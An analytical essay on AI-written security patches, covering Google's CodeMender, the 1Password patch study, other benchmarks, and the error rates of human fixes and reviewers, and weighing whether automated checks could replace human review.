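In October 2025, Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, announced a patching agent with many more checks. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes the agent, which is built on Gemini's Deep Think models and uses a debugger and a code browser to trace a crash to its cause. Its tools include static analysis, which examines code without running it, and dynamic analysis, which observes the program as it runs. It can also use fuzzing, differential testing and constraint solvers.

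Two further checks rely on language models. A critique tool points out the differences between the old and new code so that the agent can look for anything it has broken. A judge checks whether a changed function still does the same job, and if it finds a problem, the agent revises the patch. These revisions probably improve many patches, but as with generated tests, the judge's approval is weaker evidence once the agent has adjusted the patch to get it.

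In one of Popa and Flynn's examples, the crash report showed a memory overflow, but the fault was in how the program tracked nested elements while reading an XML file. CodeMender found the cause and changed only a few lines. The example is encouraging because other agents often handle this kind of bug by adding a guard at the point of the crash, though Google chose which examples to show.

In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code. Human researchers at Google reviewed every patch before submitting it. Each fix therefore passed the automatic checks and Google's review before a project accepted it. The total doesn't show how many patches failed at each stage. If 80 patches had passed the automatic checks, the checks would be nearly good enough to work alone, but if 400 had passed, people would have rejected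 most of them.

CodeMender can also protect code before anyone finds a specific bug. Google used it to add bounds-safety annotations to parts of libwebp, a widely used image library. The annotations specify how much memory each pointer may access, and the compiler adds checks that prevent access beyond that limit. In 2023, attackers used an overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones without any action by the owners. Popa and Flynn say the annotations would have made that vulnerability, and most other overflows in the annotated code, impossible to exploit.

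This work suits automatic checking better than ordinary patching does. The annotated library should treat every valid image exactly as before, so any difference on a valid image is a mistake, and nobody has to decide which differences the developers wanted. The compiler also protects against overflows that nobody has found, so nobody has to write and review a separate patch for each one. An annotation can still be wrong, and if one gives a table's size as 255 colours when it has room for 256, the program could fail on a valid image. Annotations also don't help with errors other than those in memory access.

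### The error rates Google has not published

Popa and Flynn said that Google intended to publish technical papers and reports on CodeMender in the following months. No such paper appears to have come out by early December 2026. Google's announcements and product documentation leave out several figures that a project would need before it relied on the checks alone:

- the share of patches that passed the automatic checks but that Google's reviewers rejected;
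- the share of submitted patches that maintainers refused or had to rewrite;
- the number of merged patches that later proved incomplete or harmful;
- the share of correct patches that the automatic checks threw away.

Google's reviewers examine every patch, so they must already be producing the first of these figures. That figure would be the best available measure of CodeMender's false discovery rate, though it would miss any errors the reviewers overlooked. The studies above are a poor substitute because they tested simpler systems with older models, mostly on Google's internal code.

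### CodeMender as a product

Since 21 July 2026, Google Cloud's customers have been able to run CodeMender on their own code. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) explain in *Now in preview* that the agent looks for vulnerabilities and confirms that each one is real by building an attack and trying it in an isolated environment. It then writes and tests a fix, and a language model judges whether the fix disrupts the application's existing behavior. The customer's developers must review and approve the patch before it enters their code.

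In *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*, Poireault (2026) describes the judge as a way to "guarantee" that changes don't break core business logic. No published result supports a guarantee. In Google's study of model judges, a fifth of the judge's approvals were wrong even in clear-cut cases.

The product also covers much more than memory errors. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* lists seven groups of languages, from C and C++ to Python and Ruby, and includes flaws in application logic and authentication. A sanitizer would not detect most of these flaws, and rerunning the agent's own attack shows only whether that attack still works. Checking that the patched application still gives the right people access requires knowing who should have it. Google lets customers give the agent such context.

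Even if Google published an error rate, it might not apply to every customer. Users can choose among four Gemini models, and the default, which was Gemini 3.5 Flash in July, is now Gemini 3.7 Flash. A stronger security model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, goes first to partners in Google's Fairwind programme, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Google would have to measure the rate separately for each model.

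In November 2026, while CodeMender was still in preview, Google added controls on what the agent may do. *Google puts new limits on AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that customers can now confine simulated attacks to a sandbox or an isolated virtual machine, and limit a scan to one folder or to recently changed files. People can also check the agent's actions before it writes local files or runs commands. These controls protect the customer's systems from the agent, but they don't make a bad patch easier to detect, and they give people more decisions to make.

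### Patches for volunteers through OSS-Fuzz

Unlike companies that buy CodeMender and choose to review its patches, open-source maintainers often cannot choose what they are sent to review. The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, closed its bug bounty programme after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. FFmpeg's maintainers criticised Google for reporting real bugs without supplying patches. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning from authors at the ACM, a society for computing professionals, that AI coding tools give maintainers more to review while many projects lack reliable funding.

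Other companies have responded by checking more before they send anything. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

On 29 July 2026, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. When OSS-Fuzz finds a vulnerability, it sends CodeMender the crash details and the code, then attaches CodeMender's patch to the vulnerability report. The integration covers only memory errors in C and C++ projects, where the pipeline already has an input that triggers the bug and a sanitizer that detects it. Kilian and Ingram point out that fuzzing produces almost no false reports, unlike AI agents that look for bugs by reading code.

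Google says it filters its patches in response to maintainers' complaints, because many projects have received AI-written patches that took more work to sort and review than they were worth. Google therefore checks each project's rules and sends nothing to projects that restrict AI-written code. Other projects can opt out. Each patch must compile, stop the crash and pass the functional tests. Google's engineers then review it before the maintainers see it.

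Very similar checks accepted many wrong patches in PVBench. CodeMender has better tools and newer models than the systems tested there, so its false discovery rate may be far lower. But Google evidently doesn't yet consider the checks sufficient, since its engineers still read every patch.

Kilian and Ingram call this review "a temporary measure during this beta phase". They don't say how good the automatic checks would have to become before it ends, or who would decide. If it ended, each project's maintainers would still review the patches and choose whether to merge them, but they would be the first people to read them.

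In 2024, Google's first-round reviewers rejected 10% to 20% of the patches that had passed the tests. At that rate, ending the review would send maintainers roughly 100 to 200 more bad patches for every 1,000 that passed. Google's paid engineers would save the time they now spend reviewing all 1,000, but volunteer maintainers would spend time finding the bad ones. The volunteers know their own code better, so they might find them faster. They might also approve some by mistake, particularly if they had come to expect Google's patches to be right.

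## Independent tests of patches by the models of 2026

Google has not published an error rate for CodeMender, but other groups have published tests of the models of 2026 on security patches. For comparison, in PVBench, which tested the models of 2025, about 48% of the patches that passed the usual tests were wrong.

*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, August 2026) reported that ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 seldom wrote a fully correct patch for six difficult vulnerabilities. The three researchers worked at Off-by-1 Labs, the research team of the password manager company 1Password. The result received wide news coverage, and other security researchers criticized it sharply.

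### Six vulnerabilities and 6,480 patches

Because a model may have seen the fix for an old vulnerability in its training data, Mierczuk and colleagues used only vulnerabilities made public in the two months before they started work on 20 May 2026. They also required that the developers' own fix change several files, functions or paths through the code. The six vulnerabilities they chose average 9.1 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that people want to fix severe vulnerabilities quickly, so they are likely to turn to a language model for help.

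One of the six, Copy Fail, lets a local user of a Linux machine gain extra privileges. Another lets an attacker escape Chrome's sandbox. The other four let an attacker run code in the mail server Exim, the message broker Apache ActiveMQ, the AI framework Spring AI, or Gemini CLI, Google's command-line AI tool.

Each model worked in three modes. It wrote a patch in one go, revised its patch with the help of a validator, or explored the problem freely. The researchers tested each mode with nine prompts per vulnerability. Some prompts gave the right cause and fix, while others left information out or gave wrong information. Each model wrote 20 patches for each combination of mode and prompt, or 540 per vulnerability. The two models wrote 6,480 patches in all.

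A patch succeeded if it closed all known exploit paths (the routes an attacker can take to the flaw) and made no erroneous change to the program's behaviour. This is close to the usual meaning of a correct patch, except that a patch could succeed while leaving open a path that nobody had found yet.

Both models graded every patch against the developers' fix, and the researchers averaged the two grades. They excluded 400 patches because the model that wrote them seemed to have looked up the real fix, which left 6,080. The table combines the totals in 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) with the breakdown of failures in TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*.

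| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Closed the vulnerability and kept the program's behaviour | 26.0% |
| Closed it but changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left at least one exploit path open | 49.3% |
| Closed it but added a new vulnerability | 2.3% |
| Left a path open and added a new vulnerability | 2.2% |

Only the first row meets the definition of success. Patches in the second row had problems such as rejecting valid input along with malicious input. Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, explains that the models often fixed the path in the proof of concept but overlooked similar code elsewhere. A Heartbleed patch that changed the TLS file but not the DTLS one would be the same kind of mistake.

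About 37.5% of the patches that closed the vulnerability were also fragile, because they blocked the way to the dangerous code without making that code safe. In Spring AI, for example, malicious input could reach a component that evaluates expressions. Both models often neutralised only selected characters in the input, so a different input might still get through. A correct fix replaces the component with a restricted one. According to 1Password, 17% of patches fixed the vulnerability robustly.

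The two models performed similarly overall, and Mierczuk and colleagues did not set out to rank them. 1Password's summary averages results across the three modes, so it does not show whether the validator helped. The company describes the effect of stronger verification as a question for further research.

### Patches that blocked the exploit but failed the definition

A September 2026 review by Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the vulnerability, according to Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*. Wheeler and the reviewers both stress that blocking one exploit is not a full repair, so the result suggests that a simple validator could have achieved little.

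If those 3,067 patches are typical of the whole set and 1Password's grades are right, about 70% of the patches that blocked the exploit did not meet the full definition. A validator that only reran the exploit would have accepted all of them. This rate is not directly comparable with PVBench's 48%, because the patches in PVBench had also passed the projects' existing tests, and 1Password chose hard vulnerabilities.

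The 26% estimate also depends on grades from language models. In the later sections of the 1Password paper, the automatic grade matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time, a figure highlighted in a hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026). Some of the disagreements may have been about whether a patch changed other behaviour, but there were so many that the estimate is only rough.

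The worst known grading error concerns patches for Copy Fail. The Linux maintainers' first fix contained an off-by-one error (a value that is wrong by one), which they corrected in the next commit. The graders judged patches against only the first fix. The same error appeared in 129 of 400 ChatGPT patches and 119 of 383 Claude patches, and the graders caught 24 of these 248 cases. Counting the 224 missed cases as new vulnerabilities would raise the share of patches that added a vulnerability from 4.5% to about 8%.

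These results are strong evidence against relying on a language model as the final judge of a patch. Two models from different companies reviewed the patches with access to a reference fix, and they missed about 90% of the cases of one error because the reference fix contained it too. The models also made this error at almost the same rate when writing patches, so agreement between them would have been weak evidence that a patch was correct.

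The graders were also too lenient on the Chrome vulnerability. About 40% of the patches that used the right overall design moved the vulnerability to another function instead of removing it, and the graders scored many of these patches as clean. flyingpenguin treats such errors as a reason to dismiss the study, but on both vulnerabilities they made the patches look better than they were, so correcting them would not strengthen the case for replacing a reviewer with the models.

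Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, raises other objections to the FLAWED paper: it contains arithmetic mistakes, overlooks earlier work such as Meta's AutoPatchBench, and describes comments from three people in the industry as "peer review". These faults lower confidence in the study but don't point to a different success rate.

Both sides have interests at stake. 1Password sells security products and introduced its new research team with this paper. Trail of Bits is OpenAI's partner in a patching programme that the paper criticises, and Hussain notes that the paper's authors used to work at Trail of Bits. However, 1Password has released all 6,480 patches and its software, so other researchers can grade the patches again.

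### Misleading prompts and hard cases

Trail of Bits also objected to the instructions. Some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or did not allow them to run tests, and the models used their default reasoning settings rather than the highest. 1Password has since acknowledged that its constraints may have limited what the models could do.

Underhill reports a "fix-success rate" of 65.0% with correct guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with wrong guidance. More detailed prompts raised the rate from 51.8% to 76.3% but did little to prevent new vulnerabilities.

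1Password's summary reports that 31% of patches were clean under correct guidance, well below Underhill's 65%, and 15% were clean under wrong guidance. Underhill's rate probably includes patches that closed the vulnerability but changed other behaviour, which would explain the difference. Both measures are about 15% under wrong guidance, which is harder to explain unless nearly every patch that closed the vulnerability in those runs was also clean.

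The 26% includes runs with deliberately wrong guidance, so the 31% is a fairer estimate for a pipeline that has diagnosed the vulnerability correctly. But no pipeline can always diagnose correctly, since a crash report often points away from the cause. Underhill adds that the models often followed a wrong instruction even when their own runs contradicted it.

The choice of vulnerabilities limits the result more than the prompts do. Testing about a thousand patches for each vulnerability shows in detail how the models did on those six, but success rates varied considerably among them, so another six could have produced a very different average. Wheeler points out that many vulnerabilities need a change to only one line or a few neighbouring lines, and that AI can be especially good at these. The two models' successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, may also do better.

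The study has no human baseline either. flyingpenguin notes that the Linux maintainers' first fix was faulty, and that the maintainers of freenginx, a web server, replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own, which let a client crash the server. Two examples are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that experts who know the code also release bad fixes.

### The cost of checking a hard patch

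Writing and validating a patch cost an average of $2.11 per attempt with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8. If a quarter of the attempts succeed, a clean patch costs roughly $8 to $11. These figures exclude the greater expense of finding out which patch is clean.

Mierczuk and colleagues, quoted by Wheeler, argue that judging such a patch often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one. Google's 2024 pipeline saved time because most of its patches were simple and Google's engineers rejected only 10% to 20% of those that passed the tests. For vulnerabilities as complex as 1Password's, AI-written patches might not save a maintainer any time, even as first drafts.

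1Password also asked the AI companies for comment. Anthropic, one of the two companies whose models were tested, replied that people should verify patches by running the program rather than by reading the code, and that experts should remain the final reviewers given current model capabilities.

### Tests with other vulnerabilities

Shen and colleagues' benchmark covers far more vulnerabilities than 1Password's test, and one of the models they evaluated, GPT-5.6 Sol, is newer than the two that 1Password tested. The researchers first checked whether AI agents repeat fixes from their training data. On SEC-bench, a set of 300 tasks based on public vulnerabilities, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original crash in 97.3% of cases. But on average, 25% of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' historical fixes. Some resemblance is natural when a bug has an obvious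 fix, so this does not prove that the models had memorised all of those patches.

To make memorised fixes less useful, the researchers moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the programs and altered the surrounding code. On these tasks, about 40% of the three best agents' patches that stopped the original crash were wrong.

That is only slightly below the 48% in PVBench, but the comparison is rough. Shen and colleagues chose vulnerabilities whose cause lies away from the crash, which makes a superficial patch more likely. PVBench also ran each project's tests before counting a patch as plausible. Still, the models of 2026 nearly always stop the crash, and stopping it remains weak evidence that the patch is correct.

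On 67 of the 213 tasks (31%), all 11 agents failed. Spending more on the models did not help, as performance levelled off well before five times the normal budget. On those 67 tasks, even a perfect automatic judge could only have rejected every patch, leaving a person to fix the vulnerability.

*P2Patch* (2026) describes a stricter check that needs no reference fix. Once a patch blocks the first exploit, the system attacks the patched program to look for another exploit of the same vulnerability. It found one in 41% of runs and confirmed each by running it, so those patches definitely failed. As with fuzzing, a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that a patch works.

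Strict tests can also make models look worse than they are. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) reports on five models, including GPT-5.5. Five of its security tests rejected valid fixes that didn't take the expected approach. Correcting the tests raised each model's success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points.

### Ninety-nine reports from Codename MDASH

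Maintainers' responses to real fixes are another kind of evidence. In the pilot that Wolf and Cochran describe, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. The pilot used Codename MDASH, a Microsoft security system. According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), several members of the MDASH team came from Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's competition.

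A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), says that Microsoft's MAI Cyber model first scanned the code and GitHub's Security Lab then removed duplicate findings. Seven Microsoft researchers checked by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out a specific solution before anyone contacted the maintainers. They spent an average of about two days on each project.

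If that means two days of one person's time, the checking took about an hour per report sent. If all seven researchers worked for the full two days, it took nearly seven hours per report. People did the final checking, so the pilot does not show how well automatic checks would have worked alone.

By 15 November 2026, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 vulnerabilities, and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release. The maintainers may not have got to the other 44 yet, so those were not necessarily rejected. The figures do not show how often the maintainers used the AI's patch as suggested, rewrote it or started afresh for the 55 fixes.

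A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said that reading and understanding a security report normally takes 30 minutes to an hour before work on the fix can start. At that rate, maintainers would need 500 to 1,000 hours just to read a thousand unchecked findings. In the pilot, 41 of the 55 completed fixes had not yet reached users through a release, and faster review would not have shortened that last step.

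### Merged fixes in Patch the Planet

Trail of Bits and OpenAI run a larger programme, Patch the Planet, which sends patches to open-source projects along with reports. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (June 2026) reports that maintainers had already merged 37 contributions. That count includes new tests, fuzzing harnesses and features that maintainers wanted, as well as security fixes.

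In a running tally for the programme, Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs across 70 codebases:

- for 466, the project had merged a fix;
- for 213, a fix was waiting for the project's decision;
- the other 1,357 appeared as reported and confirmed.

These categories add up to the total, so the tally apparently counts each bug once. Projects had merged a fix for 23% of the bugs. They had merged 69% of the 679 fixes that were either merged or waiting.

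Neither percentage is an acceptance rate for AI-written patches, because the tally has no category for fixes that maintainers refused and its total includes reports closed during triage. The tally also does not show how many patches Trail of Bits' engineers corrected or discarded before submission, or how many of the 466 merged fixes later proved incomplete.

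## When a fix could be released without a reviewer

A maintainer can merge a faulty patch, whoever wrote it. To replace human review, automated validation has to do at least as well as the people who now write, review and release fixes, taking their delays into account.

### How often human fixes fail

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were wrong and had affected users. For concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time, the share was 39%. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post about the study, adds that almost half of the mistakes were serious enough to cause crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems.

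The developers who wrote the wrong fixes often didn't know the code, and in 27% of cases they had never touched the files involved. According to Yin and colleagues, the reviewers usually didn't know the code either.

A 2017 study covered 4,080 security fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. For 440 of the vulnerabilities, developers made further related changes more than a day after the first fix. The researchers read a random 50 of these cases. In 26, the first patch had not fully closed the vulnerability, and in 17 it had introduced a new error (four cases had both faults). This sample suggests that about 7% of all the security fixes were incomplete and about 5% introduced new errors. Both figures are probably too low, because the researchers could find a later correction only if it was explicitly linked to the vulnerability or the first patch. Incomplete patches took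 a median of half a year to correct, and patches that introduced errors took a median of a month.

Human developers make many of the same mistakes as AI systems. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, studied 26 faulty security fixes in the Linux kernel. Some developers had treated the crash instead of its cause. One removed an assertion, after which the kernel could release the same block of memory twice. Others overlooked a second copy of the fault, as in a fix for several Linux file systems that left out tmpfs. There were also simple slips, such as a patch that cleared the same variable twice and left another uninitialised. Nobody noticed the resulting data leak for 1,564 days.

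Attackers take advantage of such mistakes. Project Zero, a security research team at Google, counts zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before a patch is available. Stone (2021) found in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* that 6 of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to vulnerabilities already made public. Stone (2022) counted at least 9 of 18 in 2022 by mid-June, and Google (2023) counted 17 of 41 for the whole year.

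In some of these cases, the earlier patch had blocked the path used in the proof of concept without fixing the cause. In 2019, Microsoft patched a vulnerability in Internet Explorer that attackers were already using, but Stone reports that even the original proof of concept still worked afterwards. Rerunning it, the first step in any automated pipeline, would have exposed the mistake.

Not all of these zero-days resulted from a bad patch. Project Zero also counts similar flaws elsewhere in a program, and two of the nine from early 2022 had been fixed properly before later changes undid the fix. The counts also measure the share of exploited vulnerabilities that were related to an earlier one, not the share of patches that fail. If 10 of 1,000 patches were bad and attackers exploited those 10 vulnerabilities plus 10 unrelated ones, half of the exploited vulnerabilities would trace back to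 a bad patch, even though only 1% of patches were bad.

### How often reviewers notice a flaw

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) describes an experiment in which 146 people, most of them working software developers, reviewed a code change with a planted vulnerability. For 80 reviewers, the vulnerability was an SQL injection, a well-known flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database request. The other 66 reviewed code that failed to check a quantity supplied by the user, much as OpenSSL failed to check the length of a heartbeat message. The researchers then told everyone who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, and invited them to look again.

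| Outcome | SQL injection | Unchecked quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 of 80 (65%) | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Found only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Someone reviewing a security patch already knows to think about security, so the results after the warning are probably the better guide. Even then, two-thirds of the reviewers missed the less familiar flaw. *Less is More* (Braz and Aeberhard, 2022) reports an experiment with 150 participants in which asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to the change, brought no significant further improvement.

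These reviewers were looking for flaws in new code. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019) studied a task closer to patch review. They asked 12 doctoral students with programming experience to repair two bugs in C programs, and gave half of them five machine-written patches for each bug. All five patches for each bug passed the tests, but only one was correct. The researchers warned the students that passing patches might be wrong.

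The six students with patches submitted 12 repairs. Seven of these were supplied patches left unchanged, and most of those seven were wrong. This group produced about as many correct repairs as the students without patches and was no faster. One of the bugs was in PHP's `substr_compare`, where the correct fix removes a condition. The students spent only about 3% of their time on patches that made such a large change. The experiment had only twelve participants, and they were working on unfamiliar code, so it can't give an error rate for maintainers. But it shows that a reviewer can reject a correct patch because it looks drastic.

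Reviewers may also judge a patch by who wrote it. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between patches for vulnerabilities. Participants tended to abandon their first choice when they learned that a language model had written it, regardless of the patch's technical merit. Google's code owners in 2024 may have had the opposite bias, since they accepted machine-written fixes more readily than their colleagues' work.

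Developers may also overestimate the security of code they write with AI help. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites an experiment with 47 participants in which developers using an early OpenAI coding model wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated it as more secure. It also cites an experiment with 58 participants that found only marginal differences in security.

AI-written code often has no human reviewer to replace. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub. Most received no review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing for the rest. Probably few of these changes were security patches, but a project that merges code unread should still compare automated validation with no review at all.

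Less careful review does not always lead to more repairs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looked at what developers in one company did in the week after merging a change. They followed AI-written changes with a bug fix 5.3 percentage points more often than other changes, but also with a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they were apparently just busier. The researchers call this result suggestive because they couldn't tell whether a later fix repaired the earlier change.

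### Why these rates don't match a benchmark's

The share of human fixes that failed (15% to 24%) and the share of plausible patches that were wrong in PVBench (48%) measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that people are two or three times as reliable as AI.

The human fixes had already gone through their projects' release processes, while nobody had reviewed the patches in PVBench. A fair comparison with the 48% would require knowing how many human patches are wrong among those that have passed the tests but not yet been reviewed, which none of the field studies measured.

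Field studies also include only the errors that somebody has noticed, whereas the PVBench researchers tested every plausible patch and compared those that passed with a known fix. If developers notice half of their wrong fixes during the study period, the true error rate is twice the measured rate.

PVBench treats the developers' fixes as correct by definition, so developers would score perfectly even if some of their fixes were faulty. A proper comparison needs the same reviewers to judge human and AI patches for the same bugs without knowing who wrote them.

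### Maintainers judge patches that passed their tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a study of roughly this kind for ordinary bugs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, paid four active maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 AI-written patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The AI patches came from five models from 2024 and 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

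The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. They accepted roughly a third to a half of the AI patches that had passed the tests, depending on the model. METR divides the AI figures by 0.68 to allow for how strict the reviewers were, so an acceptance rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the passing AI patches would still be rejected. As a share of all tasks, the adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

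The maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't solve the reported problem, some broke other code, and others worked but were too verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The maintainers accepted only slightly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's patches failed only on code quality. A security patch rejected for its style might still protect users, so METR's result is not a false discovery rate.

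The maintainers refused about 15 of the 47 human patches, although their own projects had merged all of them. On average, they considered the human patches 90% of the way to being ready, so a refusal often meant that a patch needed changes first, not that it was wrong. The AI systems had no chance to respond to requests for changes. The maintainers also had to work without their usual automated tests, which may have made them more cautious.

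### What reviewers decide

Maintainers who read a security patch settle several questions that no check now in use can settle by itself:

- What is the program meant to do? The crash report for PHP's `range()` did not show that the function should accept '0' and reject an array.
- Which compatibility costs are acceptable? Differential testing can reveal that a patch to OpenSC changes the response to a failed request. Someone still has to decide whether programs that rely on the old response should have to adapt.
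- Can the project maintain the fix? A correct patch may be so long or so unlike the surrounding code that volunteers would struggle to change it safely later.
- Who answers for it? If the patch breaks a hospital's server or leaves the hole open, somebody has to respond to the users, correct the advisory and repair the damage.

People don't always have to answer these questions one patch at a time. The heartbeat standard already specified that a receiver should silently discard an over-long message, so a test could have checked any patch for this behavior. A company could also accept responsibility for every patch its pipeline releases without having someone read each one. But people would still have to decide which patches a general rule covers, and a new vulnerability may raise a question that nobody foresaw.

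### Delay against error

One reason to drop review is that AI systems find vulnerabilities and write fixes faster than people can check them. Overloaded reviewers may also do worse work. *Incorrect bug fixes* lists tight deadlines and a narrow focus on the reported bug among the main reasons for bad fixes.

Speed is the other reason. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working exploit. This weakens embargoes, in which developers keep a vulnerability secret until a fix is ready, so Madhavapeddy wants projects to patch and release faster. An open-source patch can itself be such a clue. In the 2017 study of security fixes, more than half of the vulnerabilities were patched in the public code over a week before disclosure.

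An invented example shows how delay and error trade off. Suppose that review takes 30 days and 5% of the reviewed patches are incomplete. Without review, patches go out at once, but 20% are incomplete. Each incomplete patch takes another 180 days to correct, which is close to the median in the 2017 study. For 100 vulnerabilities, the total exposure is:

- with review, 100 × 30 + 5 × 180 = 3,900 days;
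- without review, 20 × 180 = 3,600 days.

Dropping review is slightly better here. But if review takes only a week, the total with review falls to 1,600 days, and keeping review is much better. In general, dropping review reduces exposure only if the review delay is longer than the rise in the share of incomplete patches multiplied by the time needed to correct one. In the example, that threshold is 0.15 × 180, or 27 days.

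This calculation treats every day of exposure as equally dangerous, which biases it towards dropping review when the vulnerability is still secret. Once a patch is out, attackers can study it to find the flaw, while users who have installed it believe they are safe and may drop other precautions. Four of the zero-days from the first half of 2022 were related to vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited, and developers had patched, in 2021. A day with a bad patch may therefore be more dangerous than a day spent waiting for a good one. The case for speed is strongest when attackers are already using the vulnerability, because waiting can then be more dangerous.

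The calculation also leaves out patches that fix the vulnerability but break the program. A bad patch to a library such as OpenSSL can disrupt every program that depends on it. After one bad update, users may also put off the next, which leaves them exposed to vulnerabilities that developers have fixed correctly.

Dropping review would not remove all of the delay either, because most of the completed fixes in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot were still waiting for a release. A project that takes a month to publish each release could protect its users sooner by releasing more often while keeping human review.

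### Arrangements between full review and none

No major patching programme appears to have published conditions under which an AI-written security patch can reach users without a person approving it. Several have published ways to reduce the risk or the work, but people still make the final decision.

One option is to restrict the pipeline to bugs that automatic checks handle well. Google does this in OSS-Fuzz, where CodeMender patches only memory errors in C and C++ projects. Google's engineers still approve each patch, a step Google calls temporary, and the project's maintainers then decide whether to merge it. The restriction makes it easier to tell whether a patch has stopped the crash, but a memory error can still have several fixes that change the program's behaviour in different ways.

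A project could also release a patch to a small share of users first and withdraw it quickly if something goes wrong. This works well for finding broken features. If a patch makes one request in 10,000 fail, a test on a million requests should produce about 100 failures. An incomplete fix is hard to find this way because the program appears to work normally until someone attacks it. Most users also remain unprotected during the trial, while attackers can already study the patch. Withdrawing the patch restores the broken feature but reopens the vulnerability. Neither Google nor Microsoft appears to have published a rule that lets staged release or quick withdrawal replace human approval of AI-written security patches.

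Shirudo, an open-source Linux tool that OpenAI and Cisco launched in November 2026, puts a temporary shield in front of a flaw instead of changing the vulnerable program. The shields use eBPF, a technology for running small, isolated programs inside the Linux kernel without restarting the machine (The Hacker News, *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits*, 2026).

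An AI agent finds a vulnerability or takes one from a public disclosure. Shirudo reproduces the exploit and builds a shield, and the agents check that the shield stops the exploit and that the service still runs. The security team can watch how the shield would affect the application before the shield blocks anything. Each protected machine loads the shield only after verifying its digital signature. Shirudo retires the shield when the real patch arrives.

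The Hacker News reports that an operator must approve the shield before it goes into service. In its own description, Cisco says only that a shield moves to active blocking when the evidence shows it is safe. That wording would also fit a system that decided automatically, so the operator's role could shrink later without a change in the basic design.

Shields share some of the weaknesses of patches. A shield may miss a variant if it blocks only the known exploit, and it will turn away legitimate requests if it blocks too much. But a guard close to the point of attack can be a reasonable stopgap, even though it is often a bad permanent fix. OpenSSL's advice in 2014 to rebuild the library without heartbeats also served as a stopgap. The operator has an easier decision than a maintainer, because a shield affects only the operator's own systems and adds no code for the project to maintain. The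 main danger is that a working shield makes the real patch seem less urgent, so users could depend for months on a defence meant to be temporary.
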